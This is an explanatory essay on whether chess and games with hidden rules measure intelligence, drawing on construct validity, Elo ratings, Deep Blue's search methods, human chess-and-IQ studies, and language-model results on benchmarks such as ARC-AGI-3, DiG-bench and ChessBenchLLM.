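# Whether chess and games with hidden rules measure intelligence

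## What a game score depends on

Game playing is one of the oldest tests of artificial intelligence, and chess has long been the favourite game. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon both wrote about computer chess, and later researchers called chess the *drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. Today researchers often test language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to reason and act.

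Chess players can look up the rules, but players in a hidden-rule test must discover some or all of the rules, the goal or the scoring by acting and watching what happens. Some newer benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) work this way, including ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 set of 135 turn-based puzzle games without instructions or stated goals.

Both kinds of test produce a score, and people disagree about what either score shows about intelligence. Intelligence is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which can be measured directly. Any test of a construct is therefore a stand-in, and may be a poor one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score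 is evidence for claims about what the tester set out to measure. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

There are three main views on the construct validity of games, or whether they measure intelligence. The first is that strong chess shows intelligence, because finding good moves in an unfamiliar position takes planning and judgement. The second is that a test with hidden rules measures something other than intelligence, since a capable player can fail it just for lack of information. The third is that intelligence consists of working out the rules, so a tester who explains them has already done the part that requires intelligence.

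### Four things a tester can state or hide

"The rules" can cover which moves a player may make, what those moves do, what counts as winning, and how the tester scores the play. A tester can tell the player any of these and hide the others.

The Laws of Chess from FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, separate legal moves, their effects, the goal and the scoring fairly neatly. Article 3 defines the legal moves. A bishop moves along diagonals, for example, and no move may leave the player's own king under attack. The same article covers the effects of moves. Moving onto an enemy piece removes it from the board, and a pawn that reaches the far edge becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Article 1 sets the goal of checkmate, an attack on the opposing king that the opponent has no legal move to answer. Article 10 awards one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for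 a loss, unless the organisers of an event decide otherwise.

A game's goal can easily differ from how it is scored. A chess player who is losing and knows that a draw earns half a point will try for stalemate, a position in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. A player who has heard only that checkmate wins has no reason to try for it. Something similar happens in ARC-AGI-3. The official prompt, printed in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contains the sentence "Your goal is to win" but doesn't mention using few actions, although the score depends on how few the model takes. Another team, in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), gave models the same kind of game with an instruction to "use as few actions as possible". A model that explores at leisure is making a mistake under the second prompt, but under the first it loses points even though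 it is doing what the tester asked.

### A newcomer at the chessboard

Suppose someone who has never seen chess plays ten games against a club player and scores zero. The meaning of that score depends on what the newcomer knew.

If a newcomer was taught all the rules before scoring zero in ten games against a club player, the score mostly reflects how the newcomer plays. They may overlook threats or think only one move ahead. They also lack the stock of familiar positions that the club player has built up over years, so ten games on a first afternoon are weak evidence of how good they could become. Missing information is no longer the obvious explanation for the score, although the newcomer may have misunderstood an awkward rule such as *en passant*, a pawn capture that is legal only on the move directly after the opposing pawn's double step.

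Now suppose the newcomer gets only a printed list of the legal moves before every turn. They can no longer fail by making illegal moves, and they can soon see on the board what the moves do. But they can't see the purpose of the game as easily, and they may lose because they have settled on a wrong one, such as taking as many pieces as possible. A sharp observer could do better by noticing that whenever the king is attacked, the list shrinks to the moves that end the attack. So a score of zero could mean that the newcomer missed this clue, or that they understood it and then played badly.

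Take the list away, and let the newcomer learn only that a move was unacceptable and, at the end, who won. The starting position offers 16 pieces and 63 other squares for each, which makes 1,008 conceivable moves. Twenty of them are legal, so a blind guess succeeds about once in fifty tries. Under the competition rules of FIDE, a player's second completed illegal move normally loses the game. Ten games would then allow twenty wrong guesses, and a player guessing blindly would more likely than not go through all ten without making one legal move. A zero from such a match is a measure of the arbiter's patience. With unlimited retries it would be more informative, because the newcomer could have noticed that every accepted bishop move ran along a diagonal, and evidently failed to. (A chess variant invented in Cambridge in 1994 works roughly like this: spectators write secret rules for the pieces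 and declare each attempted move legal or illegal. The players there do at least know that they are after the king.)

In the last case, the newcomer knows how the pieces move but has not been told that the game has a goal. They might spend the afternoon arranging their pieces symmetrically. The goal of chess is especially hard to infer from watching play, because the Laws forbid capturing the king, so the capture that the whole game is about never happens on the board. Someone who takes intelligence to be skill at reaching a given goal will say that the zero is not the newcomer's failure. The ARC Prize Foundation would be inclined to say that it is, at least where the game contains enough cues, since *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the four abilities that the benchmark is meant to test. More data about the ten games would not settle this disagreement.

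Experiments can resolve other ambiguities. A tester can give the same task with and without its rules stated. *Witness* (2026), a suite of interactive puzzle games, makes this comparison for eight games by adding a card with the rules to the prompt. With the card, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 97.8, close to the ceiling and 34.1 points higher than with a general prompt of the same length. Qwen3.8-27B scored 10.1, only one point higher. Most of Opus 5's difficulty had therefore come from not having the rules. Qwen could hardly play these games even with the rules, so its low score without them is nearly useless as evidence about whether it can discover rules.

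### Unstated rules and unknown rules

A language model playing ordinary chess can look like one of these newcomers while being in a quite different situation. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) began each turn by telling the model that it was a professional chess player with the black pieces, and that it could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. They did not explain how a bishop moves or what checkmate is. When a model tried an illegal move, it received the position and a message that the move had failed.

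A person who had never seen chess would be badly stuck if the rules were not stated. A language model was trained on text that contains them, so they are part of its prior, which is whatever a player knows or assumes before the first move.

One experiment in *LLM CHESS* gives a rough idea of how much chess the models had already learned. Kolasani and colleagues removed the option of asking for legal moves and had two models play against an opponent that moved at random. o4-mini's share of the available points fell from 95.0% to 86.7%, and Grok 3 Mini's fell from 63.3% to 36.7%. Both are 2025 models that were run at low reasoning effort, and the absolute figures are out of date. But a player ignorant of the rules would have scored close to zero, because repeated failed attempts at a move lost the game. Both models had plainly learned a good deal about which moves are legal, and o4-mini had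 learned this much better than Grok 3 Mini.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of rules that are both hidden and new. The researchers wrote 70 text games that did not exist anywhere on the internet, and they keep 49 of them private. They tell both human and machine players that they will have to figure out the rules themselves. They do give players some information, and a comparison with *LLM CHESS* shows how much two prompts without rules can differ.

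| | *LLM CHESS* | *DiG-bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Available on request | Listed every turn |
| What moves do | Absent from the prompt, familiar from training | Hidden and new |
| What counts as winning | Absent from the prompt, familiar from training | Hidden and new: the player must find out which states complete a level |
| Scoring | Absent from the prompt, and partly the designers' own invention | Mostly stated: reach as high a level as possible within a limited number of steps and lives |

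The bottom row implies that *LLM CHESS* has a few hidden rules of its own, though hardly anyone would call it a hidden-rule test. A game stops as a draw after 100 moves, and a model loses if it uses up three attempts at a valid action or ten exchanges without moving. These limits are not in the prompt or in any chess book. Most of the low scores among models without special training in reasoning reveal very little about chess skill, because 71.9% of those models' games were lost through failure to produce an acceptable action and only 2.8% through checkmate.

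Much of the confusion in the wider debate comes from treating unstated and unknown rules as the same thing. A model that plays decent chess from a prompt without rules learned them in training and did not have to discover them, so its success is no reason to expect it to do well on DiG-bench. A newcomer to chess needs the rules explained but a language model does not, so it is also a mistake to call hidden-rule tests unfair on the grounds that nobody could play chess without an explanation.

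Whether a rule is hidden therefore depends on the player as much as on the prompt. It can also change with time, because a newer model may remember a rule that earlier models had to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this in its two earlier benchmarks, which represent coloured grids as arrays of numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning, the correct code for that colour, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training.

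Scores on new games also depend on prior knowledge. In one of the public DiG-bench games, the player has to discover that knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Someone who knows the logic puzzles about truthful knights and lying knaves presumably has an advantage. Every game draws on some prior knowledge, but designers can reduce such advantages by choosing which knowledge a game draws on.

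### From results to a number

Chess results usually take the form of an Elo rating, a number for playing strength computed from results against opponents of known strength. The system rests on a formula for the expected score, which Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives for a player A with rating R_A against a player B with rating R_B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

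When a player rated 1700 faces one rated 1500, the exponent in the Elo formula is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. That player should collect about 76 points from 100 games, with each draw counting as half a point. A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

An unknown player's rating is the one at which the formula's expected total score equals the player's actual total. A player who scores 76% against opponents rated 1500 gets a rating of 1700. This method can't rate a newcomer who has lost all ten games, because no finite rating has an expected score of zero.

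Real games follow the formula only approximately. In Milvang's example of a 2500-rated White against a 2300-rated Black, White wins 69.3% of the games and draws 17.3%, an average score of 0.78 where the formula predicts 0.76. White's advantage from moving first probably explains at least part of the difference. Larger discrepancies had built up over the years, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed the rating scale to bring predictions back in line with results. A rating also depends on the pool of players used to calculate it. Kolasani and colleagues tied their ratings to the website chess.com, where the average user is rated about 611. On that scale, a program that picks legal moves at random is rated about −122, and the newcomer with only a list of moves would start at roughly the same level. The formula predicts that such a player would score between one and two points in a hundred games against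 the average user.

The formula gives zero points for a loss, whether the player blundered, made an illegal move or misunderstood the goal.

A language model's score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes observations to the model, returns its moves and controls what it can remember. For *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested the model on the same games with two harnesses, both at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 98.6% with a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

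A human player's score can also depend on whether notes are allowed. FIDE forbids chess players to consult notes during a game, whereas Battleday and colleagues encouraged the people who tried DiG-bench to keep a pen and paper beside them.

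## The case for chess as a test of intelligence, and the evidence against it

In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the first article on the subject. He thought the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help people build machines for translation, logical deduction and routing telephone calls. He gave four reasons for starting with chess. The first three were that its rules define legal moves and winning exactly, that it is neither trivial nor too hard, and that its separate squares and pieces suit a digital machine. The fourth was that most people believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that plays well "will force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow our idea of what thinking is.

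Of Shannon's reasons for choosing chess, only the common belief that playing it well requires thinking bears on intelligence, while the others explain why chess is convenient for a programmer. Shannon did not argue that the belief was true. He also did not predict whether people would accept that machines can think or narrow their definition of thinking once a machine succeeded.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote one of the first chess programs in the late 1950s. *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*, by the historian Ensmenger (2011), quotes Simon as writing in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

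The claim had a reasonable basis at the time. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes the three men's program as the first that aimed to imitate how grandmasters play. If playing good chess requires thinking roughly as a grandmaster does, then a program that plays well has captured something important about human thought. The argument fails if there is another way to play well.

The comparison with fruit flies dates from 1965, when the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess. In a longer article, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), Ensmenger argues that researchers also chose chess for practical and cultural reasons. Players had long recorded their games in a notation that was easy to adapt for computers, and the game had prestige. Geneticists similarly adopted the fruit fly partly because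 it thrives in laboratories. The founders of AI also tended to see chess as central to intelligence. The Computer History Museum traces their outlook to a philosophical tradition, going back to Aristotle, that ranks logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social abilities.

### How Deep Blue won

Shannon's article also sets out the basic method a computer used to beat the world champion 47 years later. A player in a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. No computer can examine all of these, so Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and estimating which side is better off in each resulting position. His sample estimate gives a player nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each of several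 pawn weaknesses, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total. The king counts for 200 points, so losing it outweighs everything else.

In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. White should play the move worth +1, even if a careless opponent would allow a higher score after one of the others. Programmers call this minimax, because White picks the largest value and assumes that Black will pick the smallest. A deeper search applies the same reasoning at every level.

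Later programmers added a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose a computer has found a move that guarantees White a score of +1. It then examines another move and finds a reply by Black that leaves White at −7. It can reject the second move at once, because Black's other replies can't raise that move's value for White.

IBM's Deep Blue combined this kind of search with powerful hardware. Ensmenger puts its average search depth at 17 to 18 single moves, or about nine by each side. By Shannon's estimate, there are about 10^27 sequences of that length, so Deep Blue must have skipped nearly all of them. The method needs little knowledge of chess, and most of that knowledge is used to estimate which side has the better position. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a whole chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory, roughly the size of 170 words of English.

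On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by winning the last game. Kasparov had never lost an official match before, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*. People now had to make Shannon's choice, and many narrowed their idea of thinking. Kasparov himself said Deep Blue was "intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", a remark that the online essay *Philosophical Implications AI Chess* uses as its epigraph.

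AI researchers had begun to change their minds much earlier. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page dates their loss of interest to the 1970s, when programs that relied on massive search started to dominate. Faster hardware made these programs stronger without anyone learning much about intelligence. Ensmenger sums this up: "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

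People also search when they play chess. Shannon observed that they work through sequences of moves and then judge the position at the end, although they examine far fewer sequences than a machine does. A more serious objection to Deep Blue than its reliance on search is that its skill was of no use for anything else. The machine that beat Kasparov could not play draughts, and its engineers had worked out in advance how it should choose a move. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki as saying that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree", meaning that only a few moves in each position are worth pursuing. A method that depends on this may be hopeless for other problems.

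Shannon had seen part of the difficulty in February 1950, when he wrote in Scientific American that a chess machine's chief weakness was that "it will not learn by its mistakes". The AI researcher François Chollet later defined intelligence in terms of learning.

### Chess skill and intelligence in people

Deep Blue's narrowness does not show that chess is a bad test of intelligence in people. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether it is. K. Anders Ericsson, who studied how experts practise, wrote with two colleagues in 2007 that IQ does not correlate with expert performance in chess.

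Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, pooled 19 studies, selected from 2,287 articles, that measured both chess skill and at least one cognitive ability. The studies covered 1,779 people in 26 separate samples. They expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had a correlation of 0.24 with chess skill (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30). The correlations for short-term memory (0.25), processing speed (0.24) and acquired knowledge (0.22) were almost the same. With the tests regrouped by content, numerical ability had the strongest correlation, at 0.35. Visuospatial ability had the weakest, at 0.13, which is surprising because chess seems to depend on picturing positions.

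Full-scale IQ had a correlation of only 0.10 with chess skill (interval −0.19 to 0.38). But this is an average of six correlations, including one of −0.51 from an elite group of young players. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24, similar to the other results.

The link was much stronger among young players and those without an official ranking. For fluid reasoning, the correlation was 0.32 in samples with an average age under 18 and 0.11 among adults, and it was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. Ericsson's theory would explain this. As *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* describes it, general ability matters while people are acquiring a complex skill, and matters less once they have built up specialised knowledge. The ACSH's *Chess Success* article quotes a different explanation from the research team, which is that strong players may all be fairly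 bright. If they hardly differ in intelligence, it can't account for much of the difference in their chess skill.

The data can't separate these explanations, or even age from skill, because all the adults were ranked and most of the young players were not. The studies also measured skill with ratings for ranked players and with chess tests for nearly all the unranked ones. Among ranked players alone, the correlation was 0.27 for the young and 0.11 for adults, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

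With a correlation of 0.24, one person's chess skill is a very poor guide to their fluid reasoning. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.06, so fluid reasoning accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. A player who is one standard deviation better at chess than average is usually ahead of about 84% of the group. The best guess is that this player's reasoning is 0.24 standard deviations above the group's average, or 3.6 points on a scale like that of IQ, where one standard deviation is 15 points. The standard deviation around that guess is 14.6 points, hardly less than the 15 for someone whose chess skill is unknown.

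If both abilities follow a bell curve, the better chess player of two people picked at random is also the better reasoner about 58% of the time. The figure is about 54% using the correlation for adults and about 60% using the one for young players.

These figures are probably a little low, because no test is perfectly reliable and the ranked players in the studies differed less in strength than ranked players usually do. Both problems weaken a correlation. Even so, MSUToday's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) went rather far in saying that intelligence "plays a significant role in determining chess skill". The link is statistically significant but small, and correlations alone can't show that intelligence determines skill.

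Comparing players with non-players gives a somewhat stronger signal. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, so a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* suggests that people with greater cognitive ability may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it, so the difference need not mean that chess makes people cleverer.

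The direction of cause matters little when chess is only used as a rough test for people, but it matters a great deal for machines. Human players have similar brains and limited time to practise, and they can't copy a skill from someone else. Quick learners get ahead under those conditions, so chess skill partly reflects how well a person learns. Engineers can remove all of these limits. They gave Deep Blue its method ready-made. A language model may have been trained on more chess games than anyone could play in a lifetime, or on very few, depending on the data its developer used. The correlation already drops from 0.32 in one group of people to 0.11 in another, so nobody should assume that it has any particular value among machines.

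### How well language models play

ChessBenchLLM, a public ranking, makes such comparisons possible for language models. Each model sees the position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. As in FIDE competitions, a second illegal move forfeits the game. The models play each other and a few programs with fixed ratings, including neural networks trained to play like people of a given strength. The ratings approximate those of the chess website Lichess, so they do not match the chess.com scale used in *LLM CHESS* or FIDE ratings.

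These are some of the ratings in mid-November 2026. The words in brackets give how much reasoning the tester asked for.

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
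| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | April 2026 | 501 | 359 to 643 | 55 |
| Random mover | n/a | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

The order of the top three models is uncertain because their intervals overlap and two of them have played 13 games or fewer. The maker of ChessBenchLLM also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

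The gap lower down is far too large to be due to chance. By the Elo formula, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct should score more than 99 points in 100 games against GPT-5.5. OpenAI made both models, and GPT-5.5, the newer one, is far better at almost everything else people use language models for. GPT-5.5 played 181 games at four levels of reasoning effort, and its ratings were consistently low, ranging from 378 to 523, close to that of a program that moves at random.

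In *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini gave the older model the written record of a supposed game between Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, another world champion, and asked it to continue the text. The model played well enough to beat Carlini. He guessed that it played well because people mostly post good games online, so a likely next move is usually also a good one.

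Two experiments support this. Carlini began a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, as people often do when joking, whereas a player trying to win would have made a sensible move. He also gave the model positions from real games, but replaced the moves leading to them with bizarre legal ones. The right move was unchanged, but the model did only half as well. Carlini suggested that it might have been imitating weaker players, or that the strange moves had made it lose track of the board. On either explanation, much of its skill depended on the game resembling those in its training data.

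GPT-5.5's low rating is harder to explain, and illegal moves are only part of the reason. At its highest effort, 96.8% of its first attempts at a move were legal, compared with 99.6% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If illegal attempts are independent and a second one forfeits the game, GPT-5.5 would forfeit about 37% of 40-move games, and the older model about 1%. But GPT-5.5 at low effort and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort make legal first attempts at almost the same rate (98.0% and 98.2%), and their ratings still differ by more than 1,300 points, so GPT-5.5 must also be choosing much worse moves than Claude Fable 5.2.

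The ratings of OpenAI's main models are just as erratic over time. At high effort, GPT-5.1 was rated 1430, GPT-5.2 1072, GPT-5.4 1148 and GPT-5.5 378. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 1587 and GPT-6 Astra 1996. All six came out between November 2025 and September 2026, when OpenAI's models improved greatly at other work. If the ratings measured intelligence, the models would have become much less intelligent in the spring of 2026 and recovered by July.

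### What else a chess score measures

A poor result can have little to do with chess, as the many games lost through unacceptable actions in *LLM CHESS* suggest. In that study, Kolasani and colleagues first had each model play 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Models specially trained in reasoning won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. The reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games, all through unacceptable actions rather than checkmate.

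The researchers then changed how the models received information, without teaching them anything about chess. When the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, so that a model no longer had to request them, o4-mini's share of the points rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Grok 3 Mini's rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, which could be luck over 30 games. Writing the board in a different standard notation raised o4-mini's score to 95.0% and made almost no difference to Grok 3 Mini's.

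Help from other models had a similar effect. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% alone, and 37.6% of its games broke off early. Kolasani and colleagues then had it and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini propose answers, which GPT-4.1 turned into a reply. The combined system scored 62.9% and completed every game. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 41.9% to 78.9% with the same setup. The helpers played chess poorly but followed instructions well, so the original scores had badly understated how well the two reasoning models could play.

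Even the best models were unimpressive against Dragon 1, a chess program with adjustable strength. The highest-rated model, o3 at low effort, had a rating of about 758. It took 71.9% of the points against the setting equivalent to 750 but only 3.0% at 1375. Some OpenAI models also ran out of time when they reasoned for longer, which counted as a loss in these matches.

A model can play chess this modestly and still be strong at other hard problems. Kolasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 had beaten 89% of competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In their chess tests, o1 scored lower than o3 against an opponent that moved at random, and o3 was only slightly better than the average chess.com user.

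A chess puzzle avoids many of these complications, because the model has to produce only one move. The research group Epoch AI built *Chess Puzzles* (2025) by having a chess program play thousands of moves against itself at varying strengths, from random openings. It kept 100 positions in which one move was clearly best and the program had missed it, excluding any that an obvious capture would solve. The positions appear nowhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Defenders of chess care about finding a good move in an unfamiliar position, and the puzzles come closer to testing that than a full game does.

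Epoch AI also tested five people on 20 of the puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. A player rated 2265 solved 50%, and one rated 1700 solved 47%. The fifth, with an online rating of 2000, solved 40%. These percentages are rough because each person tried so few puzzles, but the task is hard even for strong club players. In December 2025, the best model scored under 40% on the full set, which is slightly easier than the sample the people saw. That score is about level with the lowest-scoring person's.

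Even scores on single puzzles depend on how the test is set up. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often lost points because they used up their allowance of text before submitting a move. Epoch AI changed the test so that a model that runs out has to name a move at once. It describes the benchmark as a plausible measure of "spatial reasoning and planning" and calls the broader significance of chess low.

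### Do better reasoners play better chess?

Defenders of chess can reply that scores do rise with reasoning ability, whatever else affects them, and there is good evidence for this. In *LLM CHESS*, models with reasoning training did far better than those without it, and they improved further when they reasoned for longer. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 623 at medium effort and 1963 at high effort, based on 34 and 51 games respectively. The model has the same knowledge of chess at both settings, so the extra 1,340 points must come from how it uses that knowledge. Almost all the top-rated models are recent reasoning models.

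But GPT-5.5's rating did not improve with extra effort. It was 523 at the low setting, 501 at the highest, and lower in between. And even if one model plays better when it reasons for longer, that does not show that the better of two models at chess is also the better reasoner.

Kolasani and colleagues addressed that question more directly by comparing their chess ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. They found a correlation of 0.686, which is far higher than the one between chess and reasoning in people but also far less certain. Their p-value of 0.089 means that a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in eleven if the two scores were unrelated. The correlation and p-value together imply that the comparison had only seven entries, which makes any true value from about −0.1 to 0.95 plausible. At least five of the seven must have been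 o3-mini or o4-mini at different levels of effort, so much of the correlation may just reflect that longer reasoning helps with both chess and programming.

If one model's chess score rises while its training and the test stay the same, that is reasonable evidence that it is reasoning better about chess. Comparisons between models are much weaker evidence, because developers rarely say how much chess their training data contained. A fairer comparison would give several models the same chess training and check whether those with higher chess ratings also did better on other reasoning tasks.

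## The case that hiding the rules measures something other than intelligence

Whatever else a chess rating measures, nearly everyone who has one learned the rules before playing a rated game. Players in a hidden-rule test have no such head start, and one objection to these tests is that a low score may show nothing more than that. Nobody seems to have published the objection as a complete argument, although psychologists and philosophers have defended ideas it relies on. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

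1. People with chess ratings knew the rules before anyone rated them.
2. A player who does not know the rules fails for lack of information.
3. A score that depends on missing information does not rank players by ability.
4. Therefore a hidden-rule score does not rank players by intelligence.

If this conclusion is right, ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench can't show that one player is more intelligent than another, however carefully their designers built the games.

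### Knowing something and showing it

The best support for the argument is the distinction psychologists make between competence, which is what someone knows or can do, and performance, which is how they behave on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines usually neglect this distinction.

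One of Firestone's examples concerns infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists tested this with puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently because they had expected them to fall. They may drop toys simply because they can't control their hands well.

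Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Image-recognition programs that had to pick from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed to show that the programs see very differently from people. But when Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from a few of the same labels, people chose the programs' labels more often than chance would predict.

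On this view, a tester who hides the rules may be making the same mistake as someone who judges an infant's grasp of gravity from dropped toys. The rule cards in *Witness* are one way to check for this mistake. Opus 5 could play those games well once it knew the rules.

Firestone's distinction does not settle the matter, because not knowing something can be a real gap in competence. Firestone points out that English speakers who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin really do lack the relevant knowledge. Likewise, a newcomer who doesn't know how a bishop moves lacks competence at chess. The dispute is over whether failing to work out the rule also shows a lack of intelligence.

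Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, offer a way to decide such cases. They call part of a task auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability the tester wants to measure. For example, a researcher can ask a language model which of two sentences is better English, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the probability check. Giving an explicit verdict is an extra skill, so a model that fails to give one may still be sensitive to grammar.

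Having to discover the rules lowers scores. Discovery is a separate skill from planning, so hiding the rules spoils a test of planning. Whether it also spoils a test of intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes working out rules, which people disagree about. Someone who thinks it does will reject the argument that a ranking is meaningless because the test-takers were missing information.

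Data do not always settle arguments about what counts as auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a solver sees ABC turn into ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. Language models had matched or beaten the average person at these puzzles, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly, and that counting is a separate skill from reasoning by analogy.

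### Unequal instructions

A study by Lampinen shows how much instructions can matter. Earlier researchers had found people better than language models at matching a verb to a distant subject, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old". As Millière and Rathkopf report, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the sentences with no introduction. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

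*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that people in such comparisons may also get practice trials and attention checks. But this unfairness comes from treating people and machines differently, and a tester can hide the rules from both. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people who got the same prompt and list of available actions as the models. Each person had one attempt at a game. ARC Prize concludes that neither side "had an informational advantage".

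This weakens the first step of the argument. It would be unfair to compare a person's chess rating with the results of a machine that had never learned the rules, but ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people who also had to work the rules out.

Ordinary standards for testing people do not require full disclosure either. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers* gives people the right to a brief explanation of a test's purpose and kind beforehand. A tester can give that explanation by telling players that they will have to discover the rules, as the DiG-bench researchers do.

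Two players can read the same prompt and start with very different information. Adults in San Francisco, where ARC Prize ran its study, have mostly spent years using screens and buttons. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games rely only on "Core Knowledge", basic notions, such as objects and counting, that people acquire early in life. That limits the advantage of experience but can't remove it, because players' expectations about a new game also affect how many moves they waste.

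### What missing information costs

Suppose a game has four unlabelled buttons that move a piece up, down, left and right. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the buttons to the directions. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, finding the right one takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

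Three presses are enough to learn which direction each button controls, provided nothing blocks the piece. The first press shows which of four directions its button controls (2 bits), the second which of the remaining three (about 1.6 bits), and the third which of the last two (1 bit).

The number of extra moves a player needs when the controls are hidden depends on the level. If the target is five squares up and five to the right on an open board, a player who knows the buttons needs ten moves. A player who doesn't know them can keep trying new buttons until they find both useful ones. On average, this player presses 1⅓ wrong buttons, and each wastes two moves, one to make and one to undo, so the average total is about 12.7 moves. One in six of these players finishes in ten moves by luck, and half need 14, although they all reason equally well.

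Suppose the buttons follow a common order, and one player is 90% sure of it because they have used similar controls. If that player considers the other 23 arrangements equally likely, their uncertainty is only about 0.9 bits. They will probably finish in ten moves and look like the better reasoner.

Players usually discover a wrong expectation about the buttons within a press or two, so it does little harm, but a wrong idea about what kind of game they are playing can last much longer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists mistaking a new game for a different one as one of three common ways the models failed.

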